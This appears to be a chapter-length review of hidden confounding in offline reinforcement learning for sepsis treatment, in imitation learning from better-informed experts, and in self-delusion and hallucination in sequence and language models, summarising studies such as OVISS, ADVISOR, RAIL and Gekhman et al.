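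*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest case of the reversal in real sepsis data. The researchers divided 21,189 intensive care stays from Boston into four-hour steps. At each step, their system sorted the patient into one of 200 states and chose one of 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

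Sorting patients into 200 states discards information. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary grouping method put patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in the same states as patients who were not in shock. Within these mixed states, doctors gave the patients in shock much higher vasopressor doses. Shock was therefore a hidden confounder for the system, because doctors were responding to information that was in the database but not in the system's states. The sicker patients in each mixed state got more treatment and died more often, so the system would choose the lower dose for everyone in that state.

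The researchers then regrouped the patients by the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Within the new states, the doses for patients with and without shock were much more similar. This is good evidence that coarse states can create confounding, and that using more of the record reduces it. The claim that mixed states lead to an overcautious policy is mostly argued rather than tested, because the published figures compare the doses within states, not the policies learned from the two groupings. Regrouping also can't recover a cue that was never in the database. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who know more than the system may get better outcomes than their estimated value suggests.

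Two other results give reason for doubt even after the regrouping. The system rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. The researchers calculated that confidence by resampling patients from the same database, which they acknowledge can't detect a bias in the data. The system also estimated that giving every patient no vasopressors and the lowest range of fluids was about as good as what the doctors did. Many patients in the data weren't in shock and needed little treatment, which may explain part of this. But one would also expect this result if untreated patients were healthier in ways that the states still missed.

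### Conservative methods

Conservative, or pessimistic, methods in offline reinforcement learning address some of these failures. They penalize actions that doctors rarely took in a given situation, so the learned policy stays close to familiar practice. A treatment no longer ranks first just because three patients who received it happened to survive. This deals with the problem that Jeter and colleagues described.

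*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* treats confounding as a separate problem. It first corrects for hidden variables using other information, such as recorded traces of them, and only then applies pessimistic estimates. The hospital with identical charts shows why the correction has to come first. Its doctors chose each action 500 times, so neither action is rare. Even if the system assumes the worst statistically plausible death rates, about 32% with a ventilator and 12% without one, it still treats nobody.

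Conservatism protects patients when doctors are nearly unanimous. If almost everyone with a certain chart gets a ventilator, a conservative system is less likely to withhold it. But when a hidden cue divides patients with the same chart into two large groups, as exhaustion does here, both actions are common, so the penalty for rare actions applies to neither.

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a conservative method to glucocorticoids, anti-inflammatory drugs whose value in sepsis is disputed. They trained their system on 3,070 patients from Boston and tested it on 372 from a database covering many American hospitals. It recommended less of these drugs than doctors gave. On the first day in intensive care, it would have treated 55% of the Boston patients, compared with 63% treated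 by doctors, and 22% of the patients in the other database, compared with 47%.

The researchers suggest that the system may be waiting for clearer physiological signs before it starts treatment. Confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked sicker than their charts indicated. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers state that the conservative method "cannot remove treatment-selection bias", and they list infection control, choices of antibiotic and clinical judgement as factors the data may not capture. Nobody has measured how much this bias distorted the policy.

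A more basic problem is that the study's estimates are too high for its scoring system. The system scored +1 for a patient who survived and −1 for one who died, and 38.6% of the Boston patients died, so the doctors' average is 0.614 − 0.386, or about 0.23. One version of the score added small daily bonuses for improvement, but a patient whose organ failure score fell from the median of 6 to zero would gain only about 0.15 from them. The study put the value of the doctors' policy at 1.84 and the learned policy at 1.94, both higher than a typical patient who survived could score. Hidden confounding can't raise an average above the highest possible score, so the error must have another cause, perhaps the fitted networks or a rescaling of the rewards. Until somebody explains it, the difference of 0.10 is weak evidence that the learned policy is better.

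### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

The largest recent study points towards more treatment. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, included 14,453 patients already receiving norepinephrine. Its AI system learned from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals. The system decided whether to start vasopressin at each hour of a patient's first five days of shock.

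The researchers tested the rule on three other datasets covering 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, and the rule would have started it in 87%, typically at about half the norepinephrine dose. Where the doctors' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

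The comparison adjusts for recorded differences between patients, which makes it more informative than the raw comparison in the imaginary hospital. The main gaps are factors the researchers could not adjust for because the study did not capture them, namely the source of the infection, the results of bacterial tests, and how soon doctors dealt with the source, for example by draining an abscess. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of antibiotics to these gaps. In *OVISS*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line, Hrishee Vaidya lists findings that doctors use at the bedside and the system lacked, including heart ultrasound and capillary refill (the time colour takes to return to skin after someone presses on it).

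It is hard to tell whether these gaps make a treatment look better or worse than it is. If doctors save vasopressin for patients who look especially ill, the drug will seem less useful than it is, and the true benefit of starting early could be larger than the study found. But a team that is quick to add vasopressin may also be quick with antibiotics, and the benefit of both would then be attributed to vasopressin. End-of-life decisions could also distort the result. When doctors and a family agree to stop aggressive treatment, the patient gets no new drugs and soon dies, and if the data omit the agreement, the lack of treatment appears to have caused the death. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that such withdrawals of treatment can lead to unsafe recommendations.

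To address this problem, Kalimouttou and colleagues added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the analysis and repeated it on restricted groups of patients. They also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result, and Murray and colleagues call the answer "moderate robustness". Adding hospital features can account for differences in quality between hospitals, but not for a more attentive team within one hospital or for what a doctor noticed about one patient.

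Randomised trials offer an outside check. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the risk ratio for death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and they consider the OVISS benefit larger than one would expect. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the trials report a ratio of risks and OVISS a ratio of odds. If 40% of patients die, roughly the rate in most of the OVISS data, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 35%, a risk ratio of about 0.88, which is just inside the trials' interval. The trials also compared giving such drugs with not giving them, whereas OVISS is about timing, so they neither confirm nor contradict the OVISS result.

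Other objections to OVISS are unrelated to hidden cues. The system gained one point for every hour that a patient survived and lost 20 for a death. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours therefore scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When the researchers gave the parts of the reward equal weight, the system no longer found a policy with a higher estimated reward than the doctors'. The learning method also did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a similar situation, which is the only weakness here that a conservative method would address.

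### Trials at the bedside

A prospective randomised trial of one of these policies would settle much of the argument. Nguyen and colleagues reported in May 2026 that no such trial of an "AI clinician" existed, and Murray and colleagues make the same point about OVISS. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to put OVISS into clinical use.

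Trials have tested simpler versions of what the policies recommend. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and earlier vasopressors. Nguyen and colleagues describe an emergency department trial that compared this general strategy with one using more fluid. Mortality was similar, and the trial stopped early because a difference had become unlikely. An intensive care trial of restricted fluids also found no reduction in deaths. Neither trial chose doses patient by patient as the AI Clinician does, so its individual recommendations could still be better than usual care. But the trials don't support the idea that doctors could save many lives just by giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier.

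Researchers can also test a learned rule directly. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a randomised trial in several hospitals of an algorithm that uses vital signs to identify sepsis patients who might benefit from a particular type of fluid. In one group, an alert prompts doctors to switch fluids, while the other group receives usual care. The algorithm classifies patients and doesn't plan a sequence of treatments, so it is much simpler than OVISS, but the trial design would work for both.

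The closest test of the OVISS recommendation is the VASSPR trial. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, hospitals follow one of two strategies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The OVISS rule typically started it at 0.20, and doctors at 0.37. A registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants and shows recruitment as closed. Doctors in the trial may still depart from the strategy for an individual patient, but what they notice at the bedside can't affect which strategy their hospital follows. The results should show whether an early start saves lives on average, but not whether the OVISS system can pick the right hour for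 each patient.

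## Copying an expert who sees more than the learner

Behaviour cloning doesn't use outcomes, so it can't wrongly infer that a treatment is deadly just because doctors give it to the sickest patients. In the hospital with a thousand identical charts, a clone learns only that doctors ventilate half of the patients with this chart, so it ventilates half of them at random.

### The averaged policy

The doctors' policy, π_E(a | x, u), depends on the chart x and the hidden cue u. With enough data, a clone that sees only x converges to

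π(a | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · π_E(a | x, u)

For the ventilator this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Weihs, Jain and colleagues prove the result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) for any learner that can represent every policy based on its own observations. They use the term "imitation gap" for the mismatch between the teacher's and student's policies. Later researchers measure the gap by how much worse the student performs.

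Among the 500 patients struggling to breathe, the clone ventilates 250, of whom 75 die, and leaves 250 without a ventilator, of whom 125 die. Among the other 500, 25 die with a ventilator and 12.5 without one. The total is 237.5 deaths, or 23.75%, compared with 18.75% under the doctors.

The record contains no sign of this. For this chart, the clone chooses each action exactly as often as the doctors did, so off-policy evaluation gives every past patient a weight of one and returns the doctors' death rate, 18.75%. The clone also passes the usual test of imitation, because no policy that sees only the chart can predict the doctors' choices better.

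Some systems always take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, so a tiny change in the data can reverse their policy. If the doctors had ventilated 51% of patients, such a system would ventilate everybody, and about 20% would die. At 49%, it would ventilate nobody, and about 27.5% would die.

The clone does five percentage points worse than the doctors. Only 1.25 of those points are unavoidable without the cue, because ventilating everybody would do no more than 1.25 points worse than the doctors. The other 3.75 come from copying a mixture of decisions that made sense only to people who had the cue. The hospital can't easily recover them, since ventilating nobody looks best in its record, but a robot that can practise in a simulator can often recover this kind of loss.

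### When averaging does harm

Averaging is harmless if the cue doesn't affect the result, as when doctors choose between two antibiotics based on what the ward has in stock. It is also harmless if the chart reveals the cue, because the clone then has nothing to average over.

Copying an expert who sees more than the learner does can do great harm when a bad action lies between two good ones. Suppose a driver steers left or right around a fallen tree, depending on which side she sees is clear, and the clone can't see which side that is. A clone trained to minimise the squared error of its steering angle learns the average of the two angles and drives into the tree, even though no driver ever did. A clone that learns the probability of each action picks a side, but picks the wrong one half the time.

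Weihs and colleagues use a corridor to show what happens over many steps. A robot starts in the middle, ten squares from either end, and can see only one square in each direction. Its goal is at one of the ends, and the teacher, which knows which one, labels every square the robot visits with the right direction. The label is "left" in half of the training runs and "right" in the other half, so the clone wanders at random until it sees an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 to reach the goal, while the teacher takes 10. A robot without the teacher's knowledge could average 19 steps by walking toward one end until it sees whether the goal is there, and turning back if it isn't. The clone doesn't learn to do this because the teacher never needs to search and so never demonstrates it.

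In a two-dimensional version, the researchers then varied how far the teacher and student could see. Students were nearly optimal when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when their teachers saw even slightly farther. The largest gaps didn't consistently produce the worst students, so the size of the gap isn't a reliable guide to how badly a student will do.

### A test based on a causal diagram

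Can anyone tell in advance whether a clone will match its expert? Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is drone footage of a highway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds (X) and one driver's acceleration (A), but from above it can't see the tail light of the car in front (U). Y is how well the driver drives. The main arrows are:

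- X → A and U → A, because the driver responds to the traffic and to the light
- A → Y, because acceleration affects the quality of the driving
- X → Y and U → Y, because the right acceleration depends on the traffic and the light

The test starts by deleting the arrows that lead out of the action, here A → Y. Any path that still connects A and Y reflects something other than the action's effect. If some set of recorded variables blocks all of these paths, cloning from exactly those variables reproduces the expert's results, even though Y is unrecorded. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that cloning will match the expert's results.

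The highway example fails the test because the path A ← U → Y remains and contains no recorded variable. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver should speed up exactly when the traffic and the tail light have the same value. The expert always follows this rule and scores 1, while the clone scores 0.5 on average. The ventilation example fails for the same reason, with exhaustion in place of the tail light. The antibiotics example passes because no arrow leads from the ward's stock to the patient's recovery.

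A second highway example shows that using more of the recorded data can make a clone worse. Here the drone also records whether a car on the left is braking. That car's driver responds to the same hidden tail light and to the weather, which affects the outcome. Among moments when the left-hand car brakes, the light and the weather are correlated, since either could explain the braking. A clone that uses the braking therefore picks up a false link between its action and the outcome. In a simulation, the distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.0018 for a clone that ignored the left-hand car and by 0.2937 for one that used it.

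Even when a case fails the test, the recorded data sometimes make imitation possible. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate result, the learner can look for a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of that result. Zhang and colleagues did this in a small simulation and reduced the difference in outcomes from 0.19 to 0.06.

However, somebody has to supply the diagram. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, call this a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a simulator whose programmers wrote the rules, but less so for a hospital ward, where two doctors might draw different diagrams.

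### Long sequences of actions

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to a series of actions by working backwards from the last one. Each action gets its own set of variables, and across a thousand steps these sets become too large to use. Tagor and colleagues make the calculation manageable by assuming that hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They solve the problem for one short window and then slide the solution along the whole sequence.

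In their robot maze, where wind disturbs the compass, this procedure keeps the robot's position, speed and joint angles and discards the compass. On the large maze, the expert reached the goal in 55.9% of attempts. A clone restricted to the selected variables succeeded in 39.8%, and a more elaborate method that infers rewards from the demonstrations succeeded in 58.9% with the same restriction. All four methods that used every recorded variable had a success rate of zero. Restricting the variables helped much less for a humanoid robot in a large maze, where the expert succeeded only 7% of the time, the restricted clone 8% and the ordinary clone 5%.

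Restricted and unrestricted versions of the same methods earned similar rewards while the wind stayed as it had been in the demonstrations. They differed only when the wind changed, so testing under the training conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem. Discarding the compass protects the robot from a misleading variable, but it doesn't give the robot the expert's cue about which way it is facing.

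### The brake light

The compass problem resembles causal confusion, in which a learned policy relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. They compare a driving system that sees the light with one whose view of the dashboard is covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first does so by relying on the light, since people who are braking usually keep braking for a moment. On the road, the first system doesn't brake until the light comes on, and the light doesn't come on until the system brakes. Both systems can see the pedestrian who made the driver brake, so neither lacks the information behind the driver's decision.

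De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks and gave only one in each pair the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act, the networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

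They also reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues, who trained systems to drive in a realistic video game, with or without a history of the car's own path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The system with history predicted human driving better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The Atari tests are stronger evidence, because the researchers added a single variable that they knew to be irrelevant. In the driving test, the history of the car's path contains useful information as well as traces of past actions, and the table can't show which the network misused.

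Their remedy is to train one network on many random subsets of the inputs and then find out which subset matters. The system can try the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about situations where the policies choose different actions. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid both steps by varying the system's starting state. They hide an observation if no part of the starting state is related to both that observation and the expert's later actions. Under their assumptions, this never hides anything the expert used, though they tested it on only two simple control problems.

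### Using history to infer the cue

History is risky for a clone, but it is also the obvious place to look for a hidden cue. If a driver slows down for no visible reason, she may have heard a siren. Shao and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that averages the expert's action over the cues that are still plausible given the history h_t, which contains all earlier states and actions and the current state:

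π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) | h_t]

When the history identifies the cue, this policy equals the expert's. Otherwise it still averages over possible cues, but over fewer of them. The system may also make an error known as self-delusion when it acts and its own past actions enter the history, because it may treat those actions as evidence of what an expert saw.

What a system learns from history also depends on which histories it trains on. If the robot in the corridor remembers its previous step and copies only the teacher's own walks, it will pick a side at random and keep going, because the teacher never turned round. It will reach the wrong end half the time. DAgger, a standard method, is meant to prepare learners for such mistakes by having the teacher label the states the learner visits. But on the way to either end, half the labels point left and half point right. *Asymmetric On-Policy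 Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reports that DAgger did worse than plain cloning when the goal was hidden.

That paper's method, ASTEROID, lets the student make an attempt, then trains it to copy the teacher's demonstration for the same hidden goal, with the failed attempt as context. If the student went to the left end of the corridor and didn't find the goal, every matching demonstration goes right. The student can therefore learn to change direction after a failed attempt, even though the teacher never searches.

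### Filtering out disturbances

History contains past disturbances too. If the recorded action is the expert's choice plus a disturbance uᵉ_t, cloning from history gives

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[uᵉ_t | h_t]

The last term isn't zero if wind has already pushed the drone off course and is still blowing. To remove this term, Shao and colleagues use an instrumental variable, a recorded source of variation that is unrelated to the hidden disturbance. Shao explains the idea with airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so expensive tickets appear to sell better in the raw data. Fuel costs also raise prices, but they affect sales only through the price. An analyst can therefore find out how price itself affects sales by comparing sales when fuel is cheap with sales when it is expensive.

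For the drone, the instrument is its position before the present wind began. Suppose the analyst selects many moments when the drone had earlier been well to the right of its line, and that at those moments it is still one metre to the right on average. The present wind is unrelated to the earlier position, so its pushes average out, leaving the pilot's own correction of half a metre to the left.

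In general, if disturbances more than k steps apart are unrelated, the right policy satisfies

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

To solve this, Shao and colleagues first train a model to predict the recent history and the current action from the older history. They then train a policy whose actions, given the predicted recent histories, match the predicted actions. In simulated ticket pricing and robot control, their method did better than earlier methods that handled only part of the problem.

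The difficulty is choosing k. Swamy and colleagues used the immediately preceding state as the instrument, which works if each disturbance affects only two consecutive actions. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) made each disturbance last for three actions, and such methods performed substantially worse. Using an older state avoids the old disturbance, but it predicts the current state less well, which makes it a weaker instrument.

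Zeng and colleagues propose using the data to choose which earlier state serves as the instrument. For each candidate, they fit a policy using that state as the instrument and subtract the policy's predictions from the recorded actions. If the remainder is still related to the earlier state, they reject that state and try another. When all relationships are linear and all the noise follows a bell curve, invalid instruments also pass this test.

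An instrument also can't supply a missing cue. It would reveal the pilot's average correction, but not a hazard that only the pilot saw.

### Learning when to disobey the teacher

A robot in a simulator can try actions and receive rewards as well as study demonstrations. A common approach is to clone the teacher first and then improve the clone through trial and error. Weihs and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. There are four doors. The first gives 1 point but opens only with a long code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and the other two each lose the player 2 points, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. The clone doesn't know, so it opens one of those three doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. A player without the teacher's information does best by learning the code, but the clone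 has learned never to try the first door.

Their method, ADVISOR, decides at each moment how much to imitate. An extra network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. If d is the difference between that prediction and the teacher's actual choice, the training objective is

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = e^(−αd)

where α sets how quickly the weight w falls. When the student's observations are enough to predict the teacher, w is close to 1 and the student imitates. When they aren't, the student learns from rewards. In the door game ADVISOR reached the best possible score of 1, while cloning averaged −0.59 and reinforcement learning alone 0. In simulated homes, it reached a given location in 88.2% of attempts, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the robot had to find a type of object instead,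 ADVISOR was far ahead early in training but finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, with 29.9% against 31.6%.

ADVISOR leaves the teacher unchanged, while A2D (Asymmetric DAgger) trains the teacher together with the student so that the teacher adapts to what the student can see. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this requires a teacher the researchers can modify. The paper's method, COSIL, keeps the teacher fixed and rewards the student for roughly agreeing with it.

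Another approach gives the hidden information to the critic, the part of a training system that estimates how good an action was, but not to the policy. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared this with copying an expert that knew the full state of the simulation. The policy that copied the expert learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same principle to robots that must move to see what they need, using extra sensors available only during training.

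### Teachers that know less

In November 2026, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, proposed preventing the gap while the teacher is still learning. RAIL trains the teacher by reinforcement learning but lets it act only on information that the student could also obtain. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The teacher acts in a simulator, which stores what the teacher and the student would each see at every moment.
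2. With the policy held fixed, two encoders learn to turn the two views of the same moment into nearly identical summaries, and to keep different moments distinguishable. An extra penalty stops the summaries from changing so quickly that they disrupt the policy.
3. With the encoders held fixed, the teacher's policy learns from rewards, using only the summaries.

After training, the student runs the same policy on its own summaries. The last two steps must be kept separate. When the researchers let the rewards change the encoders too, private information leaked into the summaries because it helped the teacher earn rewards, and the student's success rate on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

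In that task, Corners, only the teacher sees which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the squares in front of it, and CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task. SITT, an earlier method, penalises the teacher for behaviour that is hard for the student to copy. The figures are the student's success rates.

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | SITT | Reinforcement learning without a teacher | RAIL |
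|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 78% | 98% |

COSIL did worse than SITT on all three tasks. In the first two, a student without any teacher learned perfectly, so adding a teacher with private information made learning worse.

Two checks support the researchers' explanation. When they gave the students the teacher's observations, the older methods came close to the teacher's performance. A separate network recovered the robot's position from RAIL's summaries every time but guessed the target corner correctly only 25.4% of the time, about as often as chance. A teacher that doesn't know the target has to visit the corners in turn, which its student can copy and which takes at most 28 of the 60 allowed moves. The success rate doesn't count moves, so it doesn't reflect the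 extra time spent searching.

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL only in simulation, and the method needs matching observations from teacher and student. They don't prove that the student can always reproduce the learned policy.

Other experiments also found that the teacher that performs best doesn't always train the best student. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained robots to find objects in simulated homes. One teacher knew where every object was, and the other had to search room by room. With 150 steps, the informed teacher found 91.3% of the objects and the searching teacher 45.7%, but the informed teacher's students found 28.3% and the searching teacher's students 31.6%. With 2,000 steps, the students found 65.5% and 72.7%, respectively. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, and the teachers also planned in different ways, so Meher and colleagues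 don't attribute the whole difference to what the teachers knew.

Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, obtained a similar result when assigning arriving patients to physicians. Policies trained on planning programs that allowed for uncertainty about future arrivals did better than policies trained on programs with full information. Letting the learner query a fully informed expert during training helped in their experiments, unlike in ASTEROID's hidden-goal tests. Such queries can correct a learner that has strayed into unfamiliar situations, even though they can't reveal what the expert knows.

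### When history says nothing about the cue

These teachers are programs, so researchers can choose what information they receive, but nobody can retrain an experienced doctor not to notice that a patient is exhausted. ADVISOR and RAIL also learn by trial and error, which rules them out in intensive care.

None of the remaining methods help with the thousand identical charts. Each patient has only one decision and no earlier record, so the history-based policy is the same 50% average as before. No recorded variable blocks the path from exhaustion to both the treatment and the outcome. An instrument wouldn't help either, because it addresses disturbances in the recorded actions, and the doctors' actions are exactly what they intended. In the performance bound that Shao and colleagues prove, more demonstrations reduce the learning error but don't change δ, the term for what the history doesn't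 reveal.

In a more extreme example by Zhang and colleagues, an expert sees a coin toss that is hidden from the learner and must choose the action that matches it. The expert always scores 1, while every policy that can't see the coin scores 0.5 on average, however many demonstrations it has learned from.

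## Language and sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A learner that can't see the coin the expert saw may still expect a score of 1, because the expert always scored 1. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. The learner treats its own action as evidence about facts that only the expert knew.

### The prize and the frog

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from transcripts that record only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Half of the transcripts read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize", so none contains a frog.

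The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has opened a box, predicts the prize with certainty. But when the model plays the game itself, it picks box 1 at random, adds "box 1" to the sequence, and again predicts the prize with certainty.

Let u be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. If the model conditions on its action, as it would on the expert's, it computes

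P(prize | a = 1) = 1 · P(u = 1 | a = 1) + 0 · P(u = 2 | a = 1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

If it treats the action as an intervention, it computes

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 · P(u = 1) + 0 · P(u = 2) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The second answer is correct. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, but a random choice reveals nothing.

The error can grow over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model without the expert's knowledge plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than, say, machine 1, to a third. But if the model also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, the odds first rise sixfold, so they end up twice as high as before it played.

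In one simulated run, a model that treated its own actions as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. The model settled on machine 1 in only one of three such runs. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it chose machine 1 in 14 of 15 rounds, counting the last five rounds of each of three runs.

### Training with the expert present

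Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which needs an expert who is present during training:

1. The model gives a probability for each action that the expert might take.
2. It draws its own action from those probabilities, and the game continues from there.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and training raises the probability that the model gave to it.

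The model also learns to predict what happens after its own actions. In the box game, half of the training games in which the model acts end with a frog, so it learns to predict a frog with probability one half. Its actions were unrelated to the hidden fact during training, so it learns not to use its past actions as evidence about that fact.

The procedure resembles DAgger and, like DAgger, doesn't teach the model to search.

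Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 but the expert in the transcript opened box 1, the transcript doesn't show what would have happened next. Another transcript that begins with box 2 comes from a game in which the prize was somewhere else, so collecting more transcripts doesn't help. In 2021 the researchers called this an open problem, though they expect the error to be negligible when the model's observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

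### Training on the model's own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader with private information who buys before a stock rises and sells before it falls, so every trade in the records is followed by a profit. A model trained on these records buys or sells at random and expects a profit either way.

They give a similar example for language models. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text, and in text written by people, a name usually means the writer knew it. The model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were the author.

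Their remedy doesn't need an expert, because the model trains on the recorded results of its own actions. They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were always the same, and the last five changed every game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten settings.

Training the model on its own games, with failures labelled as such, made its predictions of success much more accurate. Their divergence from the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero means perfect agreement. But the model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training couldn't provide the last five settings. The expert data were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. The experiments used small models and invented games, and the researchers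 leave full-scale language models to future work.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the model's own future actions. In each of a game's three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners usually does the same. Yet if the model started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win. In effect, it treats its first diamond as evidence that a player choosing at random will make the later choices.

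The researchers prove that repeatedly training the model on its own winning games leads to an optimal policy if the model starts with some chance of taking every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

### Answers that the writer knew and the model did not

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on questions with human-written answers. This is behaviour cloning, and the hidden cue is whatever the writer knew that the model doesn't. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) points out that drawing an answer from the averaged policy is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it. The model gives no sign that any information was missing. Conversely, a model that knows more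 than the writer may imitate the writer by asking questions even though it doesn't need the answers.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to factual errors in a 2023 talk. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a model is fine-tuned to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. This teaches the model to state what it knows if it learned the fact in earlier training, but to answer without knowing if it didn't. The people who write the answers usually can't tell which facts the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from the answers of a larger one.

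Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and adds a qualification. Unlike the prize, the film's title doesn't change, so the model can memorise it. This is harmless unless the model generalises and starts making up answers to other questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts with varied prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

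The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. With a dataset of only unknown facts, the longer training reduced test accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. On facts that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the datasets, accuracy in percent was roughly

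36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3N

where K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and N is the same for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

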